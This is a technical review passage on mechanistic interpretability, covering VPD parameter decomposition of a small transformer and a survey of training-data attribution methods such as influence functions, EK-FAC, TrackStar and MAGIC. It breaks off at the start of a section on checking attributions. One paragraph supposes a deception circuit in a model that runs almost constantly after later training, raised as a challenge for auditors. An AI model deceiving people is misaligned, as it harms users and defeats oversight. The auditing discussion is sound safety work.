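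A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, and they need not be perpendicular. A 2-by-2 matrix could have three subcomponents, one for each of three features represented in two dimensions. The number is still limited. A participant in the forum thread on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* argued that superposition can give a network more features than dimensions, but not more circuits than weights.

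The remainder $\Delta$ makes the total exactly equal to the original weights. Its importance is zero by definition, so the network has to work without it. Otherwise the remainder could do most of the computation while the subcomponents explained very little.

The causal importance function is an eight-layer transformer. Based on the dimensions Bushnaq and colleagues list, it has roughly half a billion parameters, compared with 28 million in the weights they decomposed. It also processes the text in both directions, so its score for a subcomponent at one word can depend on later words. An analyst can examine a subcomponent without this function but needs it to find out when the subcomponent matters.

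The mask is

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ lies between 0 and 1. At importance 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. At importance 0, the mask can take any value. At importance 0.2 with $r_c = 0.5$, it is 0.6.

VPD chooses $r_c$ in two ways. For random masks, it samples $r_c$ uniformly for a random selection of the weight matrices. For adversarial masks, it uses gradient ascent to repeatedly adjust $r_c$ so that the output gets worse. During training, this search takes three steps per batch and carries its values over to the next batch. For evaluation, it starts afresh, takes more steps and uses the same values for every text in the batch, so that it finds systematic faults rather than faults specific to one text.

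The training loss has five terms:

| Loss | What it penalises | Requirement it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed output under the worst masks found | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Random reconstruction | Changed output under random masks | Mechanistic faithfulness |
| Importance | High importance scores | Minimality |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important often | Simplicity |
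| Remainder size | A large $\Delta$ | Parameter faithfulness |

Both reconstruction losses use the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when the two are identical.

The importance loss sums $g_c^p$ over subcomponents and positions, with $p$ falling from 2 to 0.4 during training. A score of $g_c = 0.5$ adds 0.25 to the loss at the start and 0.76 at the end, while a score of 1 always adds 1. This increase in the relative penalty on intermediate scores pushes them towards 0 or 1.

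The frequency loss multiplies each subcomponent's total importance $n_c$ in a batch by $\log_2(1+n_c)$. Suppose a subcomponent is fully important at eight positions, four for each of two unrelated roles. Splitting it into one subcomponent per role leaves the importance loss unchanged at 8, but the frequency loss falls from $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ to $2\times4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$. The researchers added this term after finding subcomponents with two roles, one for inputs with a large positive component along $v_c$ and another for inputs with a large negative one.

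They advise anyone running VPD to watch mainly the damage from newly searched adversarial masks and the number of subcomponents in use per position, which should be well below the rank of the original matrices. The output with only the important subcomponents switched on is less informative, because training directly for it gives nearly perfect reconstruction without capturing more of the computation.

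### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large text collection. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, 9,972 ended up alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, a token position used about 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent. The second layer had only 848 alive subcomponents, and the fourth had 3,472.

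How well the decomposed model predicts text depends on which subcomponents stay on. All the decomposed versions in the table leave out the remainder.

| Version | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

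Pretraining compute recovered is the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss as the decomposed network. With only the important subcomponents on, the network predicts text about as well as the original did 12 per cent of the way through training. Small increases in loss lower the score sharply because loss falls very slowly late in training, so a rise of 0.01 is equivalent to losing almost 18 per cent of the compute. The only comparison the team could find was a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries, which recovered 10 per cent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD replaced every layer of a much smaller model, and the two models may not have used their training compute equally well.

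The team also compared VPD with transcoders, which replace a layer with a sparse substitute. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. With the same number of active pieces, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did, under all three ways of counting the pieces. But VPD trains on the network's final output, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's activations. When the team trained and tested both methods on matched objectives, VPD no longer had an overall advantage. Transcoders still did well mainly on the objective they were trained on, while VPD did better on the others.

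An intruder test checked whether the subcomponents made sense. A language model sees several texts on which a subcomponent is active and one on which it isn't, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20 per cent of the time. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders when a subcomponent counted as active only if its importance was above 0.1, and much worse when any nonzero importance counted. The threshold seems fair, since ignoring the scores below it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

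### Testing for feature splitting

Larger learned dictionaries tend to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones. A feature for cities might become separate features for Polish cities, French cities and so on. This is called feature splitting, and it makes the number of features in a model hard to determine, because the count grows with the size of the dictionary.

VPD should resist splitting one mechanism into many subcomponents, because its random masks may leave unneeded subcomponents on. Suppose it split a mechanism into ten near-copies, each able to do the whole job, and marked only one as important at a time. The masks would leave the other nine at half strength on average, so the output would be about 5.5 times its correct size.

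The test is to increase the capacity and count the pieces that the decomposition uses. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. Between 6,500 and 7,000 were alive each time, and sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. (A subcomponent counts as alive here if it activates at least once per million tokens. The count of 9,972 used a different definition, so the two aren't directly comparable.) By contrast, when the transcoder dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 entries, the number of live features grew almost in proportion.

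The SPD paper reported something similar to splitting under a heavy importance penalty. In the forum thread on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the VPD team attributed this result to a mathematical bug that allowed negative masks. A stable count is good evidence that the number of pieces isn't just a consequence of the chosen capacity, but it doesn't show that each piece is a real mechanism.

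### Attention spread over several heads

Each attention layer in this model has six heads. Head 1 in layer 1 looks like a standard "previous-token head" because it puts about 60 per cent of its attention on the preceding token. An analyst working head by head would probably give it that label without examining it further.

VPD instead decomposes the query and key matrices for all six heads together. Within each head, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ then becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents:

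$$h_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K h_j = \sum_{c,d} (v_c^\top h_i)\,(u_c^\top u_d)\,(v_d^\top h_j)$$

Here $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $d$ over key subcomponents. The middle factor uses only the parts of $u_c$ and $u_d$ that belong to the given head, and the formula leaves out the rotation for token position. Layer 1 has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents, so there are at most 720 pairs to examine.

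One pair of subcomponents, a query and a key, accounts for most of the previous-token behaviour. They are important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens respectively, and they interact strongly at short distances in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Previous-token attention in this layer is therefore one mechanism spread over several heads. The heads seem to collect different information from the earlier token, although the evidence for that is weak.

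The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which responds to punctuation, line breaks and some linking words. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text, and different heads attend to it at different distances. Head 1 is also involved in this behaviour, so switching off the whole head would disturb two mechanisms while leaving parts of both running in other heads.

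Activations can also mislead about what a subcomponent does. Another query subcomponent in layer 1 activates on verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems", but it is usually causally important only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is a problem", because otherwise no matching key appears earlier in the text. The matching is imprecise, and the subcomponent sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

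### Small circuits that leave out most of the computation

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. To find the circuit, the researchers froze the subcomponents and trained new importance scores that had to preserve only this prediction. When they switched off all the unimportant subcomponents at once, the remaining six gave "her" a probability of 0.895. The circuit had two paths that were easy to interpret. One carried the information that "princess" is female forward to the next word, and the other encoded that a pronoun often follows "lost".

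This small circuit predicted "her" with more confidence than the full model, which is a warning sign. When an adversarial search was allowed to switch parts of the other subcomponents back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents could produce the word on their own, but they didn't suppress the other computations that would have produced a different one.

Including adversarial masks in the search gave a circuit of 150 subcomponents. This circuit was still incomplete, since the adversarial search could lower the probability to 0.443. For "The prince lost", the circuit had 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appeared at the same position in the "princess" circuit.

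Another prompt, "< u , v", gave a more direct check. The model predicts a closing angle bracket next with probability 0.547. Removing layer 1's attention output subcomponents at the last position from the full model lowered this to 0.015. When the same subcomponents were removed from the circuit, where everything unimportant is switched off, the probability stayed at about 1. An analyst who tested only the circuit would wrongly conclude that layer 1's attention doesn't matter here.

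Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the published work on circuits. It could help explain why Chen and colleagues found two nearly separate circuits for one task in GPT-2, since each circuit only had to work when everything else was set to zero.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

Because subcomponents are pieces of the actual weights, an analyst can change one and put it back into the model. The team found six subcomponents in layer 2 that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to ordinary colons. They replaced the output direction $u_c$ of one subcomponent with a direction that points away from the token "o". This subcomponent's input value $v_c^\top h$ is negative on emoticons, so its product with the new direction promotes "o". The edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

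They compared the edit with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small low-rank change to the weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples did less damage than the hand edit to the text around emoticons, but more damage elsewhere. With 947 examples, LoRA beat the hand edit on both measures. They also say they picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents that handled emoticons and did little else. So the edit shows that the subcomponent's label is roughly right, but not that hand editing is a better way to change a model.

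A hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuned only chosen subcomponents of the same model. It got better results after switching to the one subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. This is a small piece of independent evidence that the labels are useful.

### How much robustness is enough

VPD meets its own third requirement only partly. The team measured the KL divergence from the original model after longer and longer adversarial searches:

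| Search steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8. So after 160 steps, the search has found combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents that, when partially removed, make the model far worse than uniform guessing.

Perfect robustness would also be the wrong target. In the earlier example of 100 components that each contribute 0.1, the contributions might just be interference from superposition that cancels in normal use. An analyst would reasonably call those components unneeded, but an unrestricted search could still keep only the ones with positive contributions and change the logit by 5.

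No agreed threshold separates harmless interference from a real fault in the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest asking which removals an analyst is likely to make and on which inputs. This works for a planned edit, where the analyst can test the exact removal. It helps less with combining thousands of local explanations into an account of the whole model, and the researchers say they don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough for that.

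### Nonlinear interactions and circuits that are always on

The circuit diagrams in the VPD paper show how strongly one subcomponent influenced another on a given prompt, but not what function connects the two, so nobody could yet run the model from its diagram alone. In an MLP, many subcomponents of the first matrix add their outputs together before the nonlinear function, so the effect of one can depend on which others are active. The diagrams reduce each interaction to a single gradient, which can be badly wrong. For example, if a softmax already puts nearly all its weight on one position, the gradient is close to zero even when removing that position's signal would change the result completely. Early measurements suggest that most of these interactions are fairly simple, but the researchers call this far from definitive.

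VPD also assumes that components are sparsely used. In the forum thread on the VPD paper, a reader objected that the most important circuits may be active on many tokens. For example, a circuit that helps a model deceive people might be rarely active in pretraining but run almost constantly after later training. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find mechanisms that are always on, such as the previous-token pair. The researcher conceded that VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in the same layer if all of them ran at every position, and didn't know how well it would handle circuits that were very common but not always on. In theory, separating such circuits lowers the training loss unless the network always uses them together.

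The reply answers only part of the objection, because the previous-token pair shows that VPD can find one constant mechanism in a matrix, not that it can separate several that overlap. An auditor looking for a pervasive behaviour should therefore be cautious about any subcomponent that is important nearly everywhere, since it may combine several mechanisms.

### Larger models

The first outside test of VPD doesn't support its team's claim, made in a forum post, that parameter decomposition was "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied VPD to one matrix from each of three models and ran the intruder test. VPD scored 37 per cent on GPT-2 small, 20 per cent on Gemma-2-2B and 22 per cent on Qwen-3-8B, where guessing gives 20. Ignoring low importance scores had rescued the results in the VPD paper, but here it left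 the two larger models near chance. Cao and colleagues also found that deleting the subcomponents that most affected a chosen activation feature was no more precise than deleting subcomponents at random.

Cao and colleagues compared VPD with their own method and trained the VPD versions themselves. VPD has many settings, and its developers say deeper models may need a longer adversarial search, so better tuning might improve the results. But no published result yet shows VPD working well on a model with billions of parameters.

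The paper's own method, ASPD, scored 68, 62 and 57 per cent on the same three matrices. It trains one sparse code that both reconstructs the model's activations, as a sparse autoencoder does, and determines which weight pieces are on. It also compares outputs at the matrix itself, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the later layers. Its pieces are easier to recognise, but ASPD gives weaker guarantees about the computation because it leaves out the losses that make the pieces add up to the original weights and that test removing them in different combinations.

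*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) scales further, to Qwen3.5-27B. It factors each matrix so that every unit has only a few input and output connections, and one version needs no data. The paper evaluates the method by how small a circuit can be while still matching the model's behaviour. Given the "princess" example, a small circuit that gives the right answer also needs to be tested to see whether it still works when parts of the rest of the network are switched back on.

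## Computing which training examples influenced an output

Parameter decomposition can show which weights make a model predict "her" after "The princess lost", but not which training texts gave the weights those values. Training-data attribution addresses this by scoring each training example's effect on a chosen behaviour.

### The leave-one-out target

Most methods try to estimate the same quantity. Take a model that someone trained on $n$ examples, remove one example $z$, retrain, and measure the change in the loss on some query $q$:

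$$\Delta(z,q) = L(\theta_{-z},\,q) - L(\theta,\,q)$$

Here $\theta$ is the original weights and $\theta_{-z}$ is the weights after retraining without $z$. The query could be "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", with the loss computed only on "Warsaw". A positive result means that the model predicts "Warsaw" less well without $z$, so $z$ had helped.

Directly computing how much each training example influenced an output takes one retraining per example, and the English part of C4, a standard collection of web text, has 365 million examples. Even that many retrainings might not be enough, because each result depends heavily on random choices such as the order of the data.

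Removing examples one at a time also misses the combined effect of a group. If a thousand documents state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, removing any one of them changes almost nothing. A complete solution would average each example's effect over every possible subset of the data, which takes $2^n$ retrainings for $n$ examples. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), a paper describing an open-source library for training-data attribution, notes that practical methods instead assume that the effect of removing a set roughly equals the sum of the individual effects.

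### Deriving the influence function

An influence function avoids retraining by asking what happens when the weight on $z$ in the training loss changes very slightly. Define

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta, z_i) + \epsilon\, L(\theta, z)$$

Setting $\epsilon = 0$ gives the original model, and $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$ completely. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the derivation in full:

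1. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\frac1n\sum_i \nabla L(\theta_\epsilon, z_i) + \epsilon \nabla L(\theta_\epsilon, z) = 0$.
2. Differentiating this with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives $H\,\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(\theta, z) = 0$. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, so it describes the curvature.
3. Solving for the change in the weights gives $\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(\theta, z)$.
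4. Multiplying by the query's gradient converts the change in the weights into a change in the query loss, and multiplying by $-1/n$ scales it to the removal of one example.

The result is

$$\Delta(z,q) \approx \frac1n\, \nabla L(\theta,q)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(\theta,z)$$

A training example scores high if its gradient points the same way as the query's. The inverse Hessian gives more importance to directions in which the loss is flat, because a small change to the loss moves its minimum a long way in those directions.

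### A worked example

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the model is a single number $\theta$ with loss $L(\theta,z) = \tfrac12(\theta - z)^2$. After training, $\theta$ is the mean, 3. The query is 6, so its loss is $\tfrac12(3-6)^2 = 4.5$.

The gradient on any number $z$ is $3 - z$, which gives −3 for the query, and the curvature $H$ is 1. For the training example 6, the formula gives $\tfrac13 \times (-3) \times (-3) = 3$. With only three examples, the true answers are easy to compute as well:

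| Example removed | New fitted value | New query loss | True change | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | −2.5 | −2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 3.125 | −1.375 | −1 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 10.125 | +5.625 | +3 |

The formula ranks the examples correctly but underestimates every effect. For the example 6, it predicts that the fitted value falls from 3 to 2, when it actually falls to 1.5. Using the correct shift would raise the estimated effect on the query loss from 3 to 4.5. The estimate would still be 1.125 too low, because the formula treats the query loss as a straight line when it curves upwards. Both errors shrink as the dataset grows, because one example among millions barely changes the fit.

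### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, that the loss curves upwards in every direction there, and that the change to the training data is small. Changing a single example in a large dataset usually satisfies the last assumption. Language models generally violate the other two, because developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, and the loss is flat in some directions and curves downwards in others. The Hessian then has no inverse, or its inverse shifts scores in the wrong direction.

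The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant to every curvature before inverting. If the curvature is 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another, the inverse gives the flatter direction 100 times as much weight. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) sets the constant to a tenth of each layer's average curvature. In this example, that is about 0.05, which lowers the ratio to about 17. Damping keeps the scores stable but moves them away from the leave-one-out effect they are supposed to estimate.

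The Hessian is also far too large to compute. A model with 100 million weights has a Hessian with $10^{16}$ entries. The methods below differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

### Gradient similarity and TrackStar

The option that takes the least compute is to leave out the Hessian and score each example by the dot product of its gradient with the query's. This score has its own justification, because a step of plain gradient descent on $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(\theta,z)$, and so lowers the query loss by about $\eta\,\nabla L(\theta,q)^\top\nabla L(\theta,z)$. TracIn sums these reductions over the training steps where the model saw $z$, usually approximating the sum from a few saved checkpoints. The version that uses only the final checkpoint is called GradSim or GradDot.

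One gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so storing one for each example is usually impossible. Libraries therefore compress gradients by random projection, multiplying each weight matrix's gradient on both sides by small random matrices. This approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, projecting to 64 by 64 reduces about 2.4 million numbers to 4,096.

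In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the calculation. They train the model slightly towards the generated text and slightly away from it, then measure how the loss on each training text changes. For a very small step, this gives the same ranking as gradient similarity, because the product of two gradients doesn't depend on their order. The method doesn't require computing a gradient for each training text, but every new query requires another pass over the training data.

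Some gradient directions are large for almost any text, and they can dominate the dot products between gradients. TrackStar reduces their effect with the matrix $\frac1n\sum_i \hat g_i \hat g_i^\top$, where $\hat g_i$ is the compressed gradient of example $i$. It mixes this matrix with one computed the same way from the queries, so that the 1,000 directions most typical of queries in general count for less. It then multiplies every gradient by the inverse square root of the mixture and compares the results by cosine similarity.

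TrackStar's main advantage is that its index of training gradients is reusable, so a new query requires only computing its own gradient and searching the index. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used it with models of up to 8 billion parameters that they had trained on English C4 (160 billion tokens). They scored every candidate example without first narrowing the search by shared words. Their version uses the optimiser's record of typical gradient sizes, which is often missing from a published model. Sindlinger and colleagues did not use this record.

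### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC keeps more of the curvature. It first replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of gradients over tokens sampled from the model's own predictions and can never have negative curvature. It then treats each weight matrix separately and approximates its block of the Fisher matrix as

$$F \approx A \otimes S$$

where $A$ summarises the inputs to the weight matrix, $S$ summarises the gradients at its output, and $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product. This is the approximation that Merullo and colleagues used to separate memorised text from other computation. The full block for a 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 5.6 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have about 10 million.

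EK-FAC makes another pass over the data to correct the eigenvalues of this approximation. The extra pass may not be worth making, because Sindlinger and colleagues found that K-FAC and EK-FAC rankings correlated at 0.97 or more in a small test with 16 pairs of queries per grammatical pattern. The rankings changed more with how the software applied the curvature. Simplifying the query gradients and scoring them in batches gave rankings that correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from compressed gradients.

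Both methods need only the final weights and the training data. In exact form, their largest computation is recomputing every training example's full gradient for each new batch of queries. Compressing the gradients after the curvature correction makes them reusable but loses some precision.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to estimate the influence of training examples on the outputs of pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. Because the models had not been fine-tuned, the influence scores help explain how a model became able to give a response, but not why the fine-tuned assistant gives that response rather than another.

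Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, tested the speed of gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model, using four H200 GPUs and 512 training sequences. Gradient similarity processed 6.9 sequences a second, so scoring 365 million examples at that rate would take about 20 months.

Their library was often many times faster than the alternatives, partly because it compressed the curvature factors and some alternatives did not. On a smaller model with no compression, it ran K-FAC and EK-FAC 1.2 to 2.1 times as fast as Bergson and 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as Kronfluence, an older EK-FAC library.

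### Datamodels and TRAK

Datamodels use retraining instead of gradients. The analyst trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's behaviour on the query, and fits a linear model that predicts this behaviour from which examples were present. In the worked example, training on {1, 2}, {1, 6} and {2, 6} gives query losses of 10.125, 3.125 and 2. Weights of 5.625, 4.5 and −2.5 for examples 1, 2 and 6 reproduce all three losses, and again only example 6 lowers the loss.

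Real datasets need far more training runs, which makes datamodels impractical for large language models. But datamodels work with any training algorithm and don't depend on assumptions about curvature.

TRAK replaces most of this retraining with a calculation. It treats the trained network as a linear model whose inputs are the network's randomly projected gradients, and computes influence in that linear model. One trained network is enough, although averaging over several makes the scores more reliable. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran TRAK on a version of Qwen3.5-4B that they had fine-tuned with LoRA.

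### Following the effect through the training run

Influence functions analyze only the end of training. Unrolling methods trace an example's effect from the training step that used it, so they don't need to assume that training reached a minimum. They also estimate a slightly different effect, that of removing the example from one update while keeping the starting weights and all other data the same.

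Suppose the model saw $z$ at step $s$ of $T$. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the effect of leaving it out under plain gradient descent as

$$\Delta(z,q) \approx \eta_s\, \nabla L(\theta_T,q)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(\theta_s, z)$$

The product in the middle, which TracIn omits, describes how later updates alter the weight change caused by training on $z$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies that change by 0.9 along a direction with curvature 1 and by 0.999 along one with curvature 0.01. After 50 updates, about 0.5 per cent of the change remains along the steep direction and 95 per cent along the flat one.

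The calculation also explains the inverse Hessian in the influence function. If an example gave the same push at every step of an endless run with constant curvature $h$, the surviving pushes would add up to

$$\eta\left[1 + (1-\eta h) + (1-\eta h)^2 + \dots\right] = \frac1h$$

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes exactly, for a given training run, how sensitive the query loss is to the weight on each training example. It replays the run and differentiates the loss backwards through every update, so the analyst has to control the run and be able to reproduce it precisely. Each query needs its own backward pass through training, unless the analyst combines several queries into one.

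Storing every intermediate state would take too much space, so the original method saves a few and recomputes the rest. For a run of $N$ steps, its storage grows with $\log N$ and its computation with $N\log N$. Bergson has an alternative that needs more storage, growing with $\sqrt N$, but its computation grows only with $N$. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model, training and scoring only its LoRA weights on 130 million tokens.

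SOURCE is an approximation that needs less of the training history. It divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and each example's gradient as constant within a segment, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints. Liu and colleagues still needed nearly eight hours to score 64 queries with SOURCE on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 76 minutes for EK-FAC in the same library. MAGIC ran out of memory on that model, even on a GPU with 183 gigabytes and with a training run of only 16 updates.

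The formula above also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers train nearly all language models with AdamW, which combines each gradient with earlier ones and rescales every weight's update separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW, AdamW-influence, and compared both formulas' predictions with the results of retraining. For a fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B at the lowest learning rate, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.33 with the original formula and 0.67 with AdamW-influence. Both did worse at higher learning rates, because each update is too large for a linear approximation.

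Quirke and colleagues advise analysts to use the method closest to full unrolling that their compute allows. In their test on a fine-tuned GPT-2, rank correlation with retrained models was 0.98 for MAGIC, 0.39 for SOURCE, 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.18 for TrackStar. The advice is hard to follow for pretraining, because many developers publish only the final weights. For such models, analysts can unroll only the fine-tuning they did themselves.

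### Bayesian influence functions

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) replaces the inverse Hessian with sampling. The method makes many small random changes to the trained weights, favouring those that keep the training loss low. It then computes how the losses on the training example and the query vary together:

$$\Delta(z,q) \approx \mathrm{Cov}_\theta\big(L(\theta,z),\, L(\theta,q)\big)$$

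If the two losses tend to rise and fall together, the example supports the query. In the worked example, the training loss implies a normal distribution for $\theta$ with mean 3 and variance ⅓. The covariances are 3.06 for the example 6, −1.94 for 1 and −0.94 for 2, close to the formula's 3, −2 and −1.

This calculation requires no matrix inverse, so flat directions no longer make the score undefined. The method needs one checkpoint and works with any architecture, including models with billions of parameters. The compute it requires depends on how many texts the analyst scores, because each sampled set of weights has to process all of them. It is therefore best suited to a short list of suspect documents, where fitting EK-FAC to the whole model would take more compute than the scoring.

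### Verbatim matching

OLMoTrace searches the training text for the longest passages that also appear word for word in the model's output, so Barez and colleagues class it as verbatim attribution. It does not estimate how much those passages influenced the output. It needs an index of the training text but no gradients or weights, so the compute it uses doesn't depend on the size of the model.

A long match is good evidence that a model may be reciting, and it gives the reader a document to check. But a match to "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" doesn't show that the model would answer differently without that document. The search also misses any document that words the same fact differently, even if the model learned the fact from it.

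### What each method needs

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | One checkpoint, or several for TracIn | One gradient per example | 110B, in a speed test |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint | One gradient per example, plus fitting; reusable index | 8B |
| K-FAC, EK-FAC | One checkpoint | Fitting curvature, then full gradients for each query batch | 52B in an analysis, 110B in a speed test |
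| TRAK | One or more trained models | Projected gradients for each model | 4B, with LoRA |
| Datamodels | Ability to retrain | Many retrainings | Small models |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints | Fitting curvature at each checkpoint | 4B, with LoRA |
| AdamW-influence | Gradients and optimiser state from each step | Pass back through the recorded run | 7B, with a sample of gradient entries |
| MAGIC | Reproducible training run | Replaying training backwards for each query | 7B, with LoRA |
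| Bayesian influence functions | One checkpoint | Running all texts through each weight sample | Billions of parameters |
| OLMoTrace | Training text only | Building a text index | Independent of model size |

All of these methods except OLMoTrace need the model as well as the training data. If the developer has not published the data, an analyst can only score texts that might have been in it.

### Choosing the behaviour

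The same method can identify different documents as influential under different settings, so analysts should choose the settings before seeing any results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports a claim about the data and ignore negative results from the others.

By default, influence methods measure behaviour by the loss on a particular text, but this loss reflects everything that makes the text likely, including its topic and style. To isolate one property, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted each training example's influence on an incorrect sentence from its influence on a correct one. Comparing "The boy hurt himself" with "The boy hurt herself" removes most of the influence from their shared content. The method needs a suitable incorrect sentence for every query.

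When a behaviour has no reference text, Bergson lets the user generate several responses to a prompt and have a language model score each one for the behaviour. Bergson then weights the gradient of each response by its score minus the group's average. If one response in four shows the behaviour, the scores 1, 0, 0 and 0 give weights of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, has another problem. Its gradient nearly vanishes on tokens that the model already predicts with confidence, which may be the tokens that state the fact. Yu and colleagues replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. The two gradients point the same way, but

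$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

At $p = 0.99$, the cross-entropy gradient is a hundredth as large. The new loss has a different gradient but doesn't require a new estimate of the curvature.

### Choosing the unit and the scale

An analyst can score whole documents or single tokens. For the gradient methods in Liu and colleagues' library, a document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so scoring each token takes little extra computation. One query was a sentence about a stingray that feeds on "caridean shrimp". In a training paragraph about the same species, the highest gradient similarity scores were on fragments such as the end of "hunts", while the K-FAC and EK-FAC scores were concentrated on "of caridean". The activations at a token's position also contain information about the preceding words, so the token's score does not measure the effect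 of deleting it.

Averaging token scores over a long document can hide the sentence that matters. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests with invented facts, gradient similarity found 1 per cent of the true source documents. Averaging only each document's ten highest token scores raised this to 30 per cent, switching to log-odds instead raised it to 35 per cent, and doing both found all of them. The facts concerned made-up function names, so the evidence was confined to a few tokens. The gain may be smaller for behaviour learned from whole documents, such as a style.

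Many methods also scale every gradient to length 1, so that a few texts with very large gradients don't rank highest for every output. The score then no longer estimates a change in loss. In the worked example, scaling gives the example 6 a score of +1 and the examples 1 and 2 a score of −1 each, which erases the difference between 1 and 2. Scaling also favours very short texts. Of the sentences Sindlinger and colleagues retrieved as most influential for facts, 22 per cent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

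### Reducing the amount of computation

Scoring only some of the weights saves time. In a test on a very small model, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) used EK-FAC on the MLP weights alone, which reduced scoring time by about a quarter but lowered accuracy from 0.61 to 0.52. An analyst who controls the fine-tuning can save much more time by training a LoRA adapter and scoring only its weights.

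Another approach is to score a sample of the corpus. Sindlinger and colleagues drew 5 million sentences from corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens. For factual queries, they added all the sentences they had identified as supporting the fact, because a random sample could easily miss them. For example, if 100 sentences in a corpus support a fact, a 1 per cent sample has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them.

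An analyst who doesn't know the source in advance can't add it to the sample. Searching first for documents that share words with the query takes little compute and finds many obvious candidates, but it misses influential documents that use different words.

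## Checking that the named training examples were the cause

An attribution method gives every training example a score, so it always returns a list of top examples, even if none of them had much effect on the output. Researchers check these lists in four main ways. They retrain the model without the top examples, compare the scores with results from many retrained models, train the finished model a little more on the top examples, or look in the list for documents already known to support the output. These checks test different claims, so a method can do well on one and badly on another.

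### Retraining without the top examples

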